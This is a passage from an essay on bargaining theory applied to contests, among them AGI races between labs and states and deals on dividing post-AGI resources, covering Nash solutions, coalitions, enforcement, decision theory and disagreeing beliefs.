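Contests often waste resources without settling anything. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2008 that opposing charities, such as those for and against gun control, should cancel out some of their spending and give the money to a cause they both support. This would help the shared cause without either side losing its relative position. Tomasik guesses at several reasons why nobody has set this up, including that each side may think its own dollars go further and refuse to cancel them one for one.

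In a race to build a dangerous technology, the factions' chances of winning can add up to less than 1, because the race may end in a catastrophe that leaves no winner. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two states compete to deploy AGI, and the less time they spend on safety research, the more likely the AGI is to cause a catastrophe. Deploying it immediately, with no safety testing, makes failure almost certain.

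Suppose A has a 30% chance of winning 100 units, B has a 50% chance, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster in which nobody gets anything. The lottery point is (30, 50), which is below the Pareto frontier because an agreement that avoided the disaster would give the factions all 100 units to divide. They have 20 units to bargain over, so A's share can be anything from 30 to 50. The plain Nash solution divides this surplus equally and gives A 40 and B 60. The weighted solution, with weights of 3/8 and 5/8, gives A 37.5 and B 62.5, which match their chances of winning if somebody wins. The plain solution therefore no longer gives proportional shares, even though both factions' values are linear.

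An agreement creates this surplus only if it makes the disaster less likely. If the factions agreed on a division but kept building the technology as recklessly as before, they could expect 80 units, the same as without a deal. If the agreement cut the risk to 5%, they could expect 95, and the plain solution would give A 37.5 and B 57.5.

The example also assumes that both factions consider a disaster exactly as bad as losing. The table shows how the plain Nash solution changes if A rates a disaster differently while B's view stays the same. On A's scale, losing is worth 0 and winning is worth 100.

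| A's value for a disaster | Value of the contest to A | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100, much worse than losing | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| 0, the same as losing | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| 50, halfway between losing and winning | 40 | 45 | 55 |

The less a faction minds a disaster compared with its rival winning, the stronger its bargaining position. Each faction therefore has a reason to understate how much it fears a disaster. If both rated a disaster above 50, they would prefer racing to any division of the resource.

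In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Gan models a contest with a much larger surplus, in which three AI labs race for commercial leadership and a catastrophe at any one of them would wipe out the stakes of all three. In his main scenario, racing has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, so each lab has about an 8% chance of surviving and winning the prize. A common limit on how much of their computing power the labs use to make AI more capable cuts the risk to 6% and raises each lab's chance to about 31%. Gan presents these numbers as an illustration, not an estimate, and treats 75% as the top of a range. If racing instead carries a 25% risk, the common limit cuts it to about 4% and raises each lab's chance from 25% to 32%.

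### Deals that a subgroup can break

With three or more factions, a deal can give each of them more than the lottery would and still fail. Suppose three equally strong factions share an 80% chance of winning 100 units, and there is again a 20% chance that nobody wins. The lottery is worth 26.7 units to each, so each would do better with an equal division, which gives them 33.3. But suppose two of them could form an alliance that would win 80% of the time. If they shared the prize equally, each could expect 40 units, so they would do better to reject the equal division and fight the third.

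The alliance isn't stable either. The third faction, left with a small chance of winning, could offer one of the allies 45 of the 80 that the two could expect together, and keep 35. The faction that lost its ally could then make a similar offer.

Jackson and Morelli describe the extreme case, in which any two of three equal countries could easily defeat the third. In any agreement, at least one country gets a third or more of the resources. The other two get at most two thirds between them, and could get almost everything by joining forces. The core, which is the set of divisions that no group can improve on by breaking away, is therefore empty.

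Three equal factions face this problem when any two of them could expect more than about 67 of the 100 units from fighting together. A stable division must give every pair at least the amount it could expect, q. Each faction belongs to two of the three pairs, so the pairs' shares add up to 200 units, and 3q can't exceed 200. An alliance that only adds up its members' chances of winning could expect 53.3 units, so a stable division is still possible. An alliance that wins 80% of the time makes a stable division impossible.

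Tomasik mentions that a stable division always exists if the game is convex, meaning that a newcomer adds at least as much to a large group as to a small one. Everyone then has a reason to join the whole group. The game in the example isn't convex, because a second member adds 53.3 units to a faction fighting alone but a third adds only 20 to an alliance of two. Tomasik doubts that real conflicts are always convex.

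The lottery point therefore gives the minimum for each faction on its own, but not for groups of factions. To know whether a deal would last, the factions would need to estimate every possible alliance's chance of winning, and ten factions could form more than a thousand alliances. Each faction may also contain smaller groups that disagree. Jackson and Morelli note that a country of rational people can still have circular preferences, as Kira's delegates do, which makes it hard to bargain with.

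Alliances can also make compromise easier. Tomasik suggests that many individuals who each want only a long life for themselves could bargain as one group, much as employees buy insurance together, so that others would not have to negotiate with each of them separately.

### Power and fairness

The lottery gives more to whoever is more likely to win, whether or not that faction deserves it. Tomasik accepts this. He recognizes that many people think everyone should have an equal say, but he thinks a compromise has to follow power, because a faction that expects 80 from fighting won't agree to 50. People who believe in equality can still make it part of their own goals. The animal welfarists, for example, may count every creature equally, although the creatures have no chance of winning and so get no share of their own.

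One of Tomasik's examples shows why this is troubling. A farmer believes in slavery and doesn't want anyone to change his mind. Tomasik says that a compromise between the farmer and his opponents would be more than 99% against slavery, because the opponents have nearly all the power. This is a good result, but not because of the bargaining. In a society controlled by slaveholders, the same method would protect slavery.

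Someone who wants equal shares can also reply that Tomasik overstates how far power determines the division. The odds of winning fix the division when a contest is free, but costs and the risk of disaster leave room for other considerations. The more destructive the contest, the fairer the agreement can be without asking the stronger side to make a sacrifice. In the war with odds of 60/40 and costs of 0.1 each, an equal split is at the edge of the bargaining range, but it would be well inside if war cost each state 0.2. If A's chance of winning is 20% and B's is 80% when somebody wins, B will accept an equal split only if there is at least a 37.5% chance that nobody wins, because B's fallback is then worth no more than 50.

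This argument doesn't help a weak faction in a contest that uses up few resources. The faction's defenders could say that the strong ought to accept less than they could win, and that an impartial judge dividing the future would ignore who was ahead. Both claims may be true, but they would change the division only if the strong cared about fairness for its own sake or someone stronger enforced the judgment. If B does care about fairness, its utility is no longer linear in its own share, and the lottery point already reflects that.

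Equal division also requires choosing whether factions or people get equal shares. If every faction gets the same share, a faction gains by splitting into two. Equal shares for every person would avoid this and come closer to the democratic intuition that Tomasik describes.

### Paying for speed

If a faction's share depends on its chance of winning, it has a reason to raise that chance before the talks begin. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first but leaves less for safety, which makes a catastrophe more likely. With more firms in the race, more of the industry's resources go to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative for them. Dziuda explains that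 a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026).

The model doesn't include bargaining over shares, but a small example can easily add it. Two factions are equally likely to win 100 units, and if both are careful, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves nothing. Either faction can move people from safety to speed. Each faction that does so raises the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points, and if only one does, its chance of beating the other rises from 50% to 60%. The second column assumes that they later agree to a plain Nash division that removes all the risk.

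| | If they never agree (A, B) | If they agree later (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 45, 45 | 50, 50 |
| Only A speeds up | 48, 32 | 58, 42 |
| Both speed up | 35, 35 | 50, 50 |

Without an agreement, A gains 3 units by speeding up while B is careful. If A expects an agreement, it gains 8 units by speeding up, because the deal will remove the extra risk A's haste creates. Expecting a settlement therefore makes racing more tempting. If both speed up, they end up with the same shares as if neither had, but they have neglected safety. If the talks then fail, they face a 30% risk of disaster instead of 10%.

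Factions can remove this temptation by fixing their shares before anyone speeds up. In the main scenario of Gan's model, labs race through the most dangerous stage of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If an equal lottery awarded the prize regardless of speed, they would take 55 months and the risk would fall to 12%. An agreement on fixed shares would have the same effect on the labs' incentives, whether the shares were equal or based on odds that could no longer change.

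The size of the drop depends heavily on Gan's assumptions. He chose how strongly the prize rewards speed so that the model would reproduce labs spending half of their computing power on research. With a starting risk of 25%, the equal lottery closes 69% of the gap between racing and the common rule, against 91% in the main scenario. Labs would still be too hasty, because each one considers only the damage to its own stake.

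It is less clear whether one faction could start by slowing down alone. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a firm that credibly commits to moving more cautiously should lead its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, however, if one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk of catastrophe falls to 57%.

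Tomasik calls the race for AGI a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither competed. But he adds that the race consists of many smaller steps at which the factions can respond to each other, so each could begin by cooperating and stop if the others didn't reciprocate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the comparison, arguing that racing is risky for the racer too, that its benefits may be smaller than people think, and that it makes rivals more likely to race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two evenly matched firms both pause as long as their technology isn't too far ahead of what they can make safe. Beyond that point both race, so they have the best chance of holding back early on.

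A faction that expects its chances of winning to grow, as Tomasik expects of the movement to help wild animals, would give up that growth if the shares were fixed early. It could ask for a share based on its expected chances at the end of the race, but its rivals have no reason to believe an optimistic forecast, and it would again have a reason to show how fast it could go.

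## Agreeing before or after the winner is known

The lottery and the realized balance of power describe the same contest at different dates, so choosing the lottery means assessing the odds earlier. Suppose faction A has a 20% chance of winning the 100 units at first, a 60% chance a few years later, and then wins. If both factions have linear values and the contest uses up no resources, A's share under the lottery is 20 units at the first date, 60 at the second and 100 at the third. By the third date the lottery has only one possible result, so it gives the same division as the realized balance of power.

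The definition of the lottery doesn't fix that date. Once one faction pulls ahead, it will want to use the current odds, and the other will want the old ones. Beforehand they have nothing to disagree about. If they share an estimate that takes account of everything they know, neither can expect the odds to move in a particular direction. For example, A's 20% might have a 1/3 chance of rising to 60% and a 2/3 chance of falling to zero. Settling now gives A 20 units, and waiting gives it a 1/3 chance of 60 units, which is equally good if its values are linear. After A has won, using the current odds instead of the old ones gives it 80 more units. Beforehand the choice of date doesn't change its expected share, so the factions need some other reason to settle early.

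### Deals that exist only under uncertainty

Insurance is one reason to agree before the winner is known. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract on a house that lightning might strike, but once lightning has struck, the insurer has no reason to sign. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, applies this reasoning to the period before an intelligence explosion, in which AI would rapidly speed up its own development.

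Its main example is a deal between the United States and China to fix their shares of future resources. Forethought assumes that without a deal, one of them will get a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that lets it take almost everything. The two agree on each side's odds of winning. Both are risk-averse, with utility equal to the base-10 logarithm of their resources, so going from 1 unit to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 10,000. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1.

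At even odds, each power's expected utility is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, which is also the utility of 100 units for certain, so 100 units is the least either would accept instead of the gamble. A guaranteed 5,000 units each is fifty times that minimum. The surplus is whatever remains after both have received their minimum.

| Chance that the US wins | US minimum | China's minimum | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
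| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both powers would accept an even split as long as the US chance is between about 8% and 92%.

Waiting reduces the surplus on average, even when one side is far ahead. If the US chance of winning is 90% and is equally likely to move to 85% or 95%, the surplus will be either 7,484 or 3,688. The average is 5,586, which is 430 less than the surplus available now. The power that is ahead might still want to hold out, because its fallback improves on average. Forethought answers that the other power can offer it a larger share of today's surplus, so both can do better by settling immediately.

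The gain depends on the assumed values and on how much the loser is left with. Linear values leave no surplus at any date, as the proof for proportional shares showed. If the winner kept 9,000 units and left the loser 1,000, each power's minimum at even odds would be 3,000 and the surplus would fall from 9,800 to 4,000. A government that mainly wants its country to survive and prosper may have values like those assumed here. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible probably doesn't, and would gain little from this kind of deal.

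Parties with linear values can gain from a different kind of deal if resources matter more to one of them in some circumstances than in others. In Forethought's example, Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that resources will do 100 times as much moral good as usual, while Ben values them equally either way. Each has 50 units. Under the deal, Ben gives Ava all of his if the stakes turn out to be high, and she gives him 6 of hers if they don't. Ben's expected holding rises from 50 to 50.4 units, and the expected good that Ava can do rises from 545 to about 1,040. Wei Dai's puzzle involves this kind of trade.

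Ava can at most roughly double her impact if Ben is the only person she can trade with, because she can buy no more than he has. In a large market she could sell everything she would hold in the low-stakes case, but her gain would still be at most tenfold, because she would be concentrating her wealth on an outcome with a 10% chance. The limit is the same if the stakes are a million times higher instead of 100 times higher.

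### When both sides do better to settle first

Economists have studied when a bargaining rule makes early agreement attractive to everyone. Thomson and Chun (1990), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, consider parties who know what they could agree on but not what will happen if they don't. Bossert and Peters (1999), in *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, describe the central condition in this work, disagreement point concavity. It requires that every party be at least as happy to settle now, using the expected fallback, as to wait and bargain from the actual one.

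If a rule F picks the agreement F(d) from the fallback d, and the fallback will be d with probability p and e otherwise, the condition is

F(pd + (1 − p)e) ≥ pF(d) + (1 − p)F(e)

for every party.

A rule that gives all parties equal gains always meets this condition. Suppose two fallbacks are equally likely, and each party would gain 10 over one and 30 over the other. The average of the two later agreements gives each party 20 more than its average fallback. Because the feasible set is convex, the parties can already reach that average now, so an immediate agreement with equal gains gives each party a gain of at least 20.

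The Nash solution doesn't always meet the condition. Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017), in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*, consider two players, the first of whom can get at most 1. If the first gets x, the second can get up to 1 − x/2. With a fallback of (0.2, 0.1), the Nash solution is (1, 0.5). If a coin toss will change the second player's fallback to either 0 or 0.2, the Nash solution after the toss will be (1, 0.5) or (0.9, 0.55). The average is (0.95, 0.525), so the second player prefers to wait for the toss.

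Kapeller and Steinerberger describe a divorcing couple who can ask a court to settle the ownership of a vase, then the cutlery, and so on. The court decides at random, so it favours neither spouse, yet one of them gains on average by going back to it. Kapeller and Steinerberger find the same problem with another standard rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of their largest possible gain.

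The first player could solve this problem by offering 0.525 immediately, since waiting creates nothing new. In general, some immediate agreement is at least as good for every party as what they expect from waiting, but the rule they use may not select it. Chun (2021), in *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems*, derives from axioms of this kind a family of rules that includes both equal gains and the Nash solution, and needs further axioms to choose between them.

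The parties may also know the possible fallbacks but not their probabilities. Bossert and Peters assume that each party then judges a rule by its smallest possible gain. Suppose two factions have square-root utilities, and one of them will have a fallback worth a quarter of the resource while the other has nothing, but nobody knows which. Each faction's smallest utility gain is about 0.34 under the Nash solution and 0.41 under a rule that gives both equal gains. Bossert and Peters prove that a rule avoids this kind of waste only if it is efficient and a change of fallback never raises one party's gain while lowering another's.

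All these results use the expected fallback, which is justified if failed talks lead straight to the contest. But the factions may get another chance to negotiate once the odds have changed. *Nash's bargaining solution when the disagreement point is random* (2005) finds that using the expected fallback in this situation requires extra axioms, including the assumption that the parties can replace the random point with some fixed point.

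A second chance to bargain can greatly reduce the weaker side's share. Suppose factions with Forethought's values are dividing 10,000 units, and A has a 20% chance of winning that will become either 60% or zero. If talks that fail now can never resume, the plain Nash solution gives A about 2,150 units. If the factions know that they will bargain again after the odds change, B's position is much stronger, because A will probably have no chance of winning, and if A does have one, B can still make a deal. B now needs 7,405 units to settle, up from 1,585. The Nash solution from these new fallbacks gives A only about 625 units, though both factions still gain by settling early.

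A further assumption is that the parties agree on their odds of winning. The bargaining range can vanish if both sides overestimate their chances, and *Waiting to Persuade* describes such optimism as the usual explanation for delay. With linear values, no deal is possible if A believes it has a 40% chance and B believes it has an 80% chance. With Forethought's logarithmic values, a deal is possible even if both powers are 90% sure of winning, because each would still accept 3,981 units out of 10,000. Yildiz's *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* studies a model where the parties disagree about who will get to make the offers. It shows that they settle immediately if they will stay optimistic for long enough, although a shorter period of optimism can delay agreement.

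### Deciding too early, and building one system

Forethought mainly worries that people will make early deals before they are wise enough. Someone who loses a fair bet may regret the result without having made a mistake, but she may also realize later that she misunderstood what she was giving up. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. A similar mistake about the resources of space could be permanent, especially if people can no longer earn back their wealth by working.

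Forethought suggests several safeguards, including tests of whether the parties understand the deal, ways to cancel deals that were clearly unwise when they were made, and a cap on what anyone can stake, such as 10% of their eventual claim. Between the two powers, a 10% cap would preserve much of the benefit. If the winner kept 9,000 units and handed over 1,000, the gamble would be worth as much to each power as 3,000 guaranteed units, compared with 5,000 under the full deal and 100 with no deal. The cap would also leave the winner with less to gain by cheating.

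The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to the forum post that accompanied Forethought and finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), asked why the parties should specify an exchange at all if they could rely on wiser successors to cancel a bad one. They could instead agree on general principles and let the successors interpret them. This makes early mistakes less harmful, but a power that has just won would have a strong interest in who interprets the principles.

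The commenter OscarD suggests that, instead of dividing the resources, the United States and China build a single superintelligence together, an AI far more capable than people. He thinks Forethought underestimates the dangers of two rival powers spreading into space, such as war, threats and a wasteful rush for resources. The joint system could contain something like Bostrom's parliament, which would give each country some influence, and trades within one agent should be easier than trades between two.

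In the version he likes better, the countries would agree on a process of moral reflection and let the system act on its conclusions. Each side presumably believes that honest reflection would favour its own values. If each is 70% confident of this and has an even chance of winning the contest, each expects 70 units out of 100 from the joint system and 50 from the contest, so even parties with linear values would prefer the joint system. But they can't both be justified in this confidence, since their estimates add up to 140%. One of them is agreeing to something it would reject with an accurate estimate.

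Another commenter, Will Aldred, adds that a united civilization would bargain from a stronger position if it ever met aliens. Michael Dickens objects to the goal itself. If the two countries can cooperate this well, he would rather they agreed not to build superintelligence until there was broad consensus on how to do so safely. That agreement would at least postpone both the contest and the lottery.

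### The winner's reason to break the deal

OscarD also hopes that a joint system would solve the problem of enforcement, the main difficulty with any division agreed in advance. Suppose A has a 20% chance of winning all 100 units, and A and B agree to split them 20/80. If A wins, it gains 80 units by breaking the deal. If B wins, it gains 20 by doing the same. Each can work this out before signing, and a faction that expects to receive nothing if it loses has no reason to promise a share if it wins. If neither would share, the winner keeps everything, as it would have without the agreement.

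Partial trust doesn't help much if values are linear. If A would certainly honor the deal and B would honor it half the time, A expects 12 units, 4 from cases where it wins and 8 from cases where it loses, compared with 20 without a deal. In general, A expects 20 + 16(b − a), where a and b are the chances that A and B would honor the deal. A faction gains from signing only if it is less likely to honor the deal than its rival.

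Risk-averse factions can sign with much less trust. If they have Forethought's values and agree to give A 2,150 units and B 7,850, a trustworthy A prefers the deal to the contest as long as there is at least a 5% chance that B would pay after winning. A trustworthy B needs at least an 11% chance that A would pay. For both, a small chance of getting more than 1 unit after losing makes up for what they may have to pay after winning. But a purely self-interested winner still breaks the deal, because once B has won, its utility is 4 if it keeps everything and 3.89 if it pays.

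One answer is to prevent either side from holding everything. Forethought suggests that two powers could grow in proportion, watch each other and retaliate against small violations. This requires that each side can observe the other's strength, that no single move can decide the contest, and that both are patient enough to value future cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites and inspections to verify their nuclear arms treaties, and in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty they limited their defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

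This works only while neither side's chance of seizing everything has risen too far above its share. With linear values and no losses from fighting, A would abandon a 20% share as soon as its chance passed 20%. Losses from fighting would make A keep the deal at somewhat higher odds, as in Fearon's bargaining range. With Forethought's values, A would keep its 2,150 units until its chance reached 83%, and B its 7,850 until 97%. A rise in A's odds from 20% to 60% would therefore break the deal in the linear case but not with Forethought's values. A secret breakthrough could still take either side past its limit before the other noticed.

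The powers could instead make shorter deals, covering, for example, only the resources they expect to use in the next 20 years. The signatories of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew what the continent's resources would be worth. But every renewal reopens the choice of date. If A's chance has risen to 60% by then, it will ask for 60% of whatever the first deal left out, and both sides have a reason to race for a better position just before the deadline.

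A commitment built in before the contest ends could hold even after one side has won. Each power might give AI systems the authority to punish violations, including those of its own government, and let the other power inspect those systems. But a power might hide an override in its own system. The two could also create a joint military force controlled by AI that both had designed, or merge some of their institutions, as European states did partly to make war between them less likely. Historically, any enforcer strong enough to restrain great powers would have been worth capturing. Forethought thinks jointly designed AI could be harder to corrupt, and is "more hopeful than not" about enforcement overall. However, the deal has to be made early to gain the most surplus, and these mechanisms would be least tested then.

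Courts can enforce private deals, but in most common-law countries, people generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet, such as a future distribution of claims to stars. They could put existing wealth in escrow, but that would limit the size of the deal to what they own now.

Reputation does the least to enforce a deal once the winner controls nearly everything, which is when enforcement is most needed. Other countries can sanction a state that breaks a treaty, but such a winner can ignore the sanctions. A reader of the newsletter edition of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* replied that powerful parties have often broken earlier deals. A winner might still care about its reputation among its allies, who may be waiting for shares it promised them.

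### Keeping a policy that no longer pays

Under some decision theories, the winner should share the resources even if nobody can make it do so. In logical decision theory, a group of such theories, an agent should choose as if it were settling what its way of deciding produces in every situation, including what other people predict it will do. Suppose A would have received a share after losing only if it was the kind of faction that shares after winning. Then, when A does win, it should share, because sharing is part of the policy that gave it the best prospects before the contest. If A considered only the effects of sharing, it would keep everything, since it has already won and sharing can't gain it anything more.

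Supporters of this view think it could slow a race to build superintelligence. Suppose two company heads would each like more time to make their systems safe but fear the other will win. Both adopt a rule to slow down and, if their own company wins anyway, to have its superintelligence work out whether the other would have followed the same rule. If so, the other's values get a share of the future. Neither can fool a system so much more capable than they are, so each can benefit from the other's victory only by really following the rule.

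Suppose that if both companies race, a catastrophe leaves nothing for anyone. If only one races, it wins 80% of the time, and if neither does, each wins half the time. With linear values, the promise of sharing gives neither company a new reason to slow down. If both follow the rule and share equally, each expects 50 units, the same as if both slowed down and the winner kept everything. Racing alone and keeping everything is worth 80. That falls below 50 only if racing alone has more than a 37.5% risk of catastrophe, and then slowing down is better even without the promise. With Forethought's logarithmic values, the promise does give each company a new reason to slow down. Half of 10,000 units for certain has a utility of 3.7, compared with 3.2 for racing alone and only 2 for slowing down without sharing.

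Critics point out that other policies are stable too. A company head might insist on racing and expect her rival to be satisfied with a 20% chance, since the alternative for him is a catastrophe. If both try this, both race. They also both race if either initially doubts that the other would reward restraint, whatever they would have agreed on with more time.

The more serious criticism is that, under the rule, company heads decide now whether to slow down, but only the winner decides later whether to share. Slowing down is at least partly visible, and the loser has already made that sacrifice by the time the winner decides. A company head can resolve before the race to share, but this requires no sacrifice and binds nobody. She may change her mind, or someone else may control the company by then. The loser also has to judge the winner before superintelligence exists, whereas the winner will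 have one to examine what the loser would have done.

A supporter can reply that a person who understands the theory, and really accepts it, won't change her mind. But the loser can't tell her from someone who only claims to accept it, and people who reach the top of such companies may be good at deceiving others. Some people would also prefer an all-or-nothing contest to giving a rival anything, so the rule offers them no gain.

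If both companies could inspect the winner's system before it took control, they could check that it would divide the resources as agreed, whoever launched it. The winner's decision theory would then no longer matter much. But the companies would have to settle the shares and open their systems to each other while both still had a chance of winning.

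## Whether the expected values are well defined

The lottery point is well defined only if each party has one favourite, everyone knows what the winner would do, the parties agree on the probabilities, and each party's values for the possible results have an average.

### Parties with several favourites

If a party has several favourites, the random dictator point is undefined unless the other parties are indifferent between them too. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt set such ties aside, but they can make a large difference. Suppose two parties have equal chances and three options:

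| Option | Party 1 | Party 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 0.9 |

Party 1 likes a and c equally. If it would pick a after winning, the lottery point is (0.5, 0.5) and the Nash solution is c, which gives party 1 its best possible result. If it would pick c, the lottery point is (0.5, 0.95). Party 2 would then refuse c, which is worth only 0.9 to it, and no gamble between the options improves on the lottery for both. Breaking the tie in party 2's favor therefore lowers party 1's payoff from 1 to 0.5 and raises party 2's from 0.9 to 0.95.

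Party 1 therefore has a reason to announce that it would pick a. This threat is credible because party 1 would lose nothing by carrying it out. The lottery normally protects against threats because an option counts only if the party picking it would really choose it, but ties weaken that protection.

The parties could assume that a tied party tosses a coin. The lottery point would then be (0.5, 0.725), and the solution would still be c. But this result depends on option a, which is worse than c for party 2 and no better for party 1, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think such dominated options shouldn't matter. If a were removed, c would be party 1's only favourite, and party 1's payoff would fall from 1 to 0.5. To keep dominated options from affecting the lottery, party 1 has to break ties in party 2's favour and accept the lower payoff.

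*The Computational Complexity of Random Serial Dictatorship* (Aziz, Brandt and Brill, 2013) describes the usual way to extend random dictatorship to ties, also called random priority. An organizer draws a random order of the parties. The first party narrows the options to its favourites, the next narrows those to the ones it likes best, and so on. No party can gain by lying about its preferences, and the procedure never selects a dominated option. With two parties it amounts to considerate tie-breaking, so the point is (0.5, 0.95) in the example. With more parties, the others may disagree about how to break a tie. If a third party preferred a to c, whichever of parties 2 and 3 came next after party 1 would choose between a and c.

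Aziz and colleagues give every order of the parties the same chance. Parties with unequal probabilities could instead fill each place in the order by drawing from the remaining parties in proportion to their probabilities. Splitting a party into identical copies would still change nothing, because once one copy has chosen, the others have no ties left to break.

Random priority is easy to run, but bargainers need to know its expected value in advance. Aziz and colleagues prove that computing the exact probabilities is #P-complete, which is strong evidence that no fast method exists, even if each party only sorts the options into good and bad. Two or three parties can list every order in which they might choose. Twenty parties have about 2.4 quintillion orders, too many to list, but they could estimate the expected value by simulating the draw thousands of times and averaging the results.

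Ties are unavoidable when people care only about their own part of an outcome. In *A New Approach to Fair Distribution of Welfare*, Babaioff and Feige (2019) consider three students who rent an apartment together. Each cares only about her own room, so she is indifferent between all assignments that give her the same room. The students can pay each other, and Babaioff and Feige require that everyone does at least as well as in a reference lottery, such as random priority. Without this requirement, payments that eliminate envy can leave two students worse off than in the lottery, because they pay the third for taking a room she would have got anyway.

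A modest faction resembles these students. In an earlier example, faction A had a 20% chance of winning 100 units but needed only 1 unit to be completely satisfied. The Nash solution gave it that unit because B expected only 80 units from the contest, which assumed that A would keep or waste the other 99 units if it won. If A would leave them to B instead, B could expect 99.8 units, and the only division both would accept gives A 0.2 units. A got the other 0.8 units only because it was assumed to be willing to withhold resources it didn't need.

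A rule for exact ties doesn't solve the whole problem, because a small change in a party's valuations can still make its outcome jump. According to *Social welfare in one-sided matchings* (2014), adding tiny amounts to the parties' values can reproduce the effect of any fixed tie-breaking rule. In the example, if party 1 valued a at 1.001, a would be its only favourite and it would end up with c, worth 1. At 0.999, c would be its only favourite and it would end up with 0.5. Neither case contains a tie, so no tie-breaking rule can remove the jump. Babaioff and Feige note that their own solution may also jump wherever the fallback's value does. The parties could smooth the jump by assuming that a winner picks between near-favourites with probabilities that change gradually, but dominated options would then count again.

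### What the winner would do

Even a winner with a single favourite may not be able to keep everything. Suppose outside powers would force any winner to leave the loser 10 of the 100 units. A, which has a 20% chance of winning, then expects 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10 = 26 units, and B expects 74. If the outside powers could restrain only B, A would expect 28. A faction that others expect to show restraint after winning gets less in a division agreed before the contest, so each faction has a reason to look ruthless.

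The winner may also trade with the loser. In the example of nearby and distant resources, A valued all the nearby resources at 100 points and all the distant ones at 1, and B had the opposite values. If the winner takes everything, the loser has nothing to trade. If the loser keeps a tenth of each resource, the value of the contest depends on how the two would bargain afterward:

| After the contest | Value to A | Value to B |
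|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | 20.2 | 80.8 |
| Loser keeps a tenth, no trade | 26.3 | 74.7 |
| Loser keeps a tenth, winner dictates the terms | 28.3 | 82.7 |
| Loser keeps a tenth, plain Nash solution | 100 | 100 |

In the last row, the loser trades its tenth of the resource the winner prizes for all of the resource it prizes itself. Both end up with 100 whoever wins, so the contest doesn't matter. This happens whenever the loser keeps about 2% or more of each resource.

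If the factions negotiate before the contest, the plain Nash solution gives them 100 each in every row, so they don't need to know which row is correct. They do need to know whether both want the same resource, as the difference between 20 and 26 units shows. They then have to predict the later bargain, in which the realized balance of power is the fallback. This may be difficult, since the winner might feel generous or vindictive by then.

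Someone may be unsure whether the staple faction in Tomasik's example would add paperclips to its staples after winning. She can average the paperclip faction's two possible fallbacks, 2/3 and 5/6, which gives 3/4 if she thinks both are equally likely. But this adds another probability for the parties to disagree about.

### Parties that disagree about the odds

Overconfidence can rule out a deal. For example, two factions with linear values might each think they have a 70% chance of winning all 100 units. The lottery disagreement point is then (70, 70), which would take 140 units to match, so no division is acceptable to both factions and the Nash formula has no options to maximize over.

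An arbitrator could scale the claims down until they add up to 100%, which would give each faction 50 units. But this rewards exaggeration, since A would get 56 units if it raised its claim to 90%. Losses from fighting could also make a deal possible, but both factions would accept an even split only if each stood to lose at least 20 units by fighting.

Risk aversion helps more. If both factions have square-root values, each would accept as little as 49 units, since √0.49 is 0.7. Their claims total 98, so each can take 50. This works as long as neither is more than about 71% confident of winning. The deal is still fragile, because the factions agree only to avoid a gamble that both consider favourable.

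A more ambitious reply is that rational parties shouldn't disagree in this way. Tomasik draws on an argument by the economist Robin Hanson. People's starting beliefs, or priors, depend on their genes and upbringing, and two people with no reason to think that one of them was luckier should adopt a common prior. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that people with a common prior who fully know each other's current estimates must have the same estimate. Two equally reliable factions that each claim a 70% chance might then settle on 50%.

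Tomasik admits that this takes time and computation that real people don't have. Many people also reject the common prior requirement, or don't think beliefs should work like probabilities. Rivals also gain by appearing stronger than they are, so A learns little from hearing that B is 70% confident if B would say that whatever it believed.

Even honest parties may have a reason not to change their minds first. In another of Tomasik's examples, Alice thinks the world has about 180 countries and Bob thinks 210. Their average is 195, which is also a good estimate. If Bob alone moves to 195, his own estimate improves, but the average falls to 187.5. Tomasik thinks two altruists can solve this by both moving. Rival factions have less reason to do so. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 70%, B puts A's chance at 30%, and an arbitrator sets A's share at the average. If A admits that 50% is more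 reasonable and B doesn't move, A's share falls from 50% to 40%.

### Betting on the disagreement

The parties could instead keep their beliefs and bet on them. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, imagine that Alice and Bob have asked a robot to divide a cake. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

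Critch and Russell prove that an agent acting for several people with different beliefs can be efficient only if it keeps adjusting the weight it gives each person's interests in proportion to how well that person's beliefs predicted what the agent has observed. Critch hopes that such methods could make two nations more willing to share a powerful AI system than to race to build their own.

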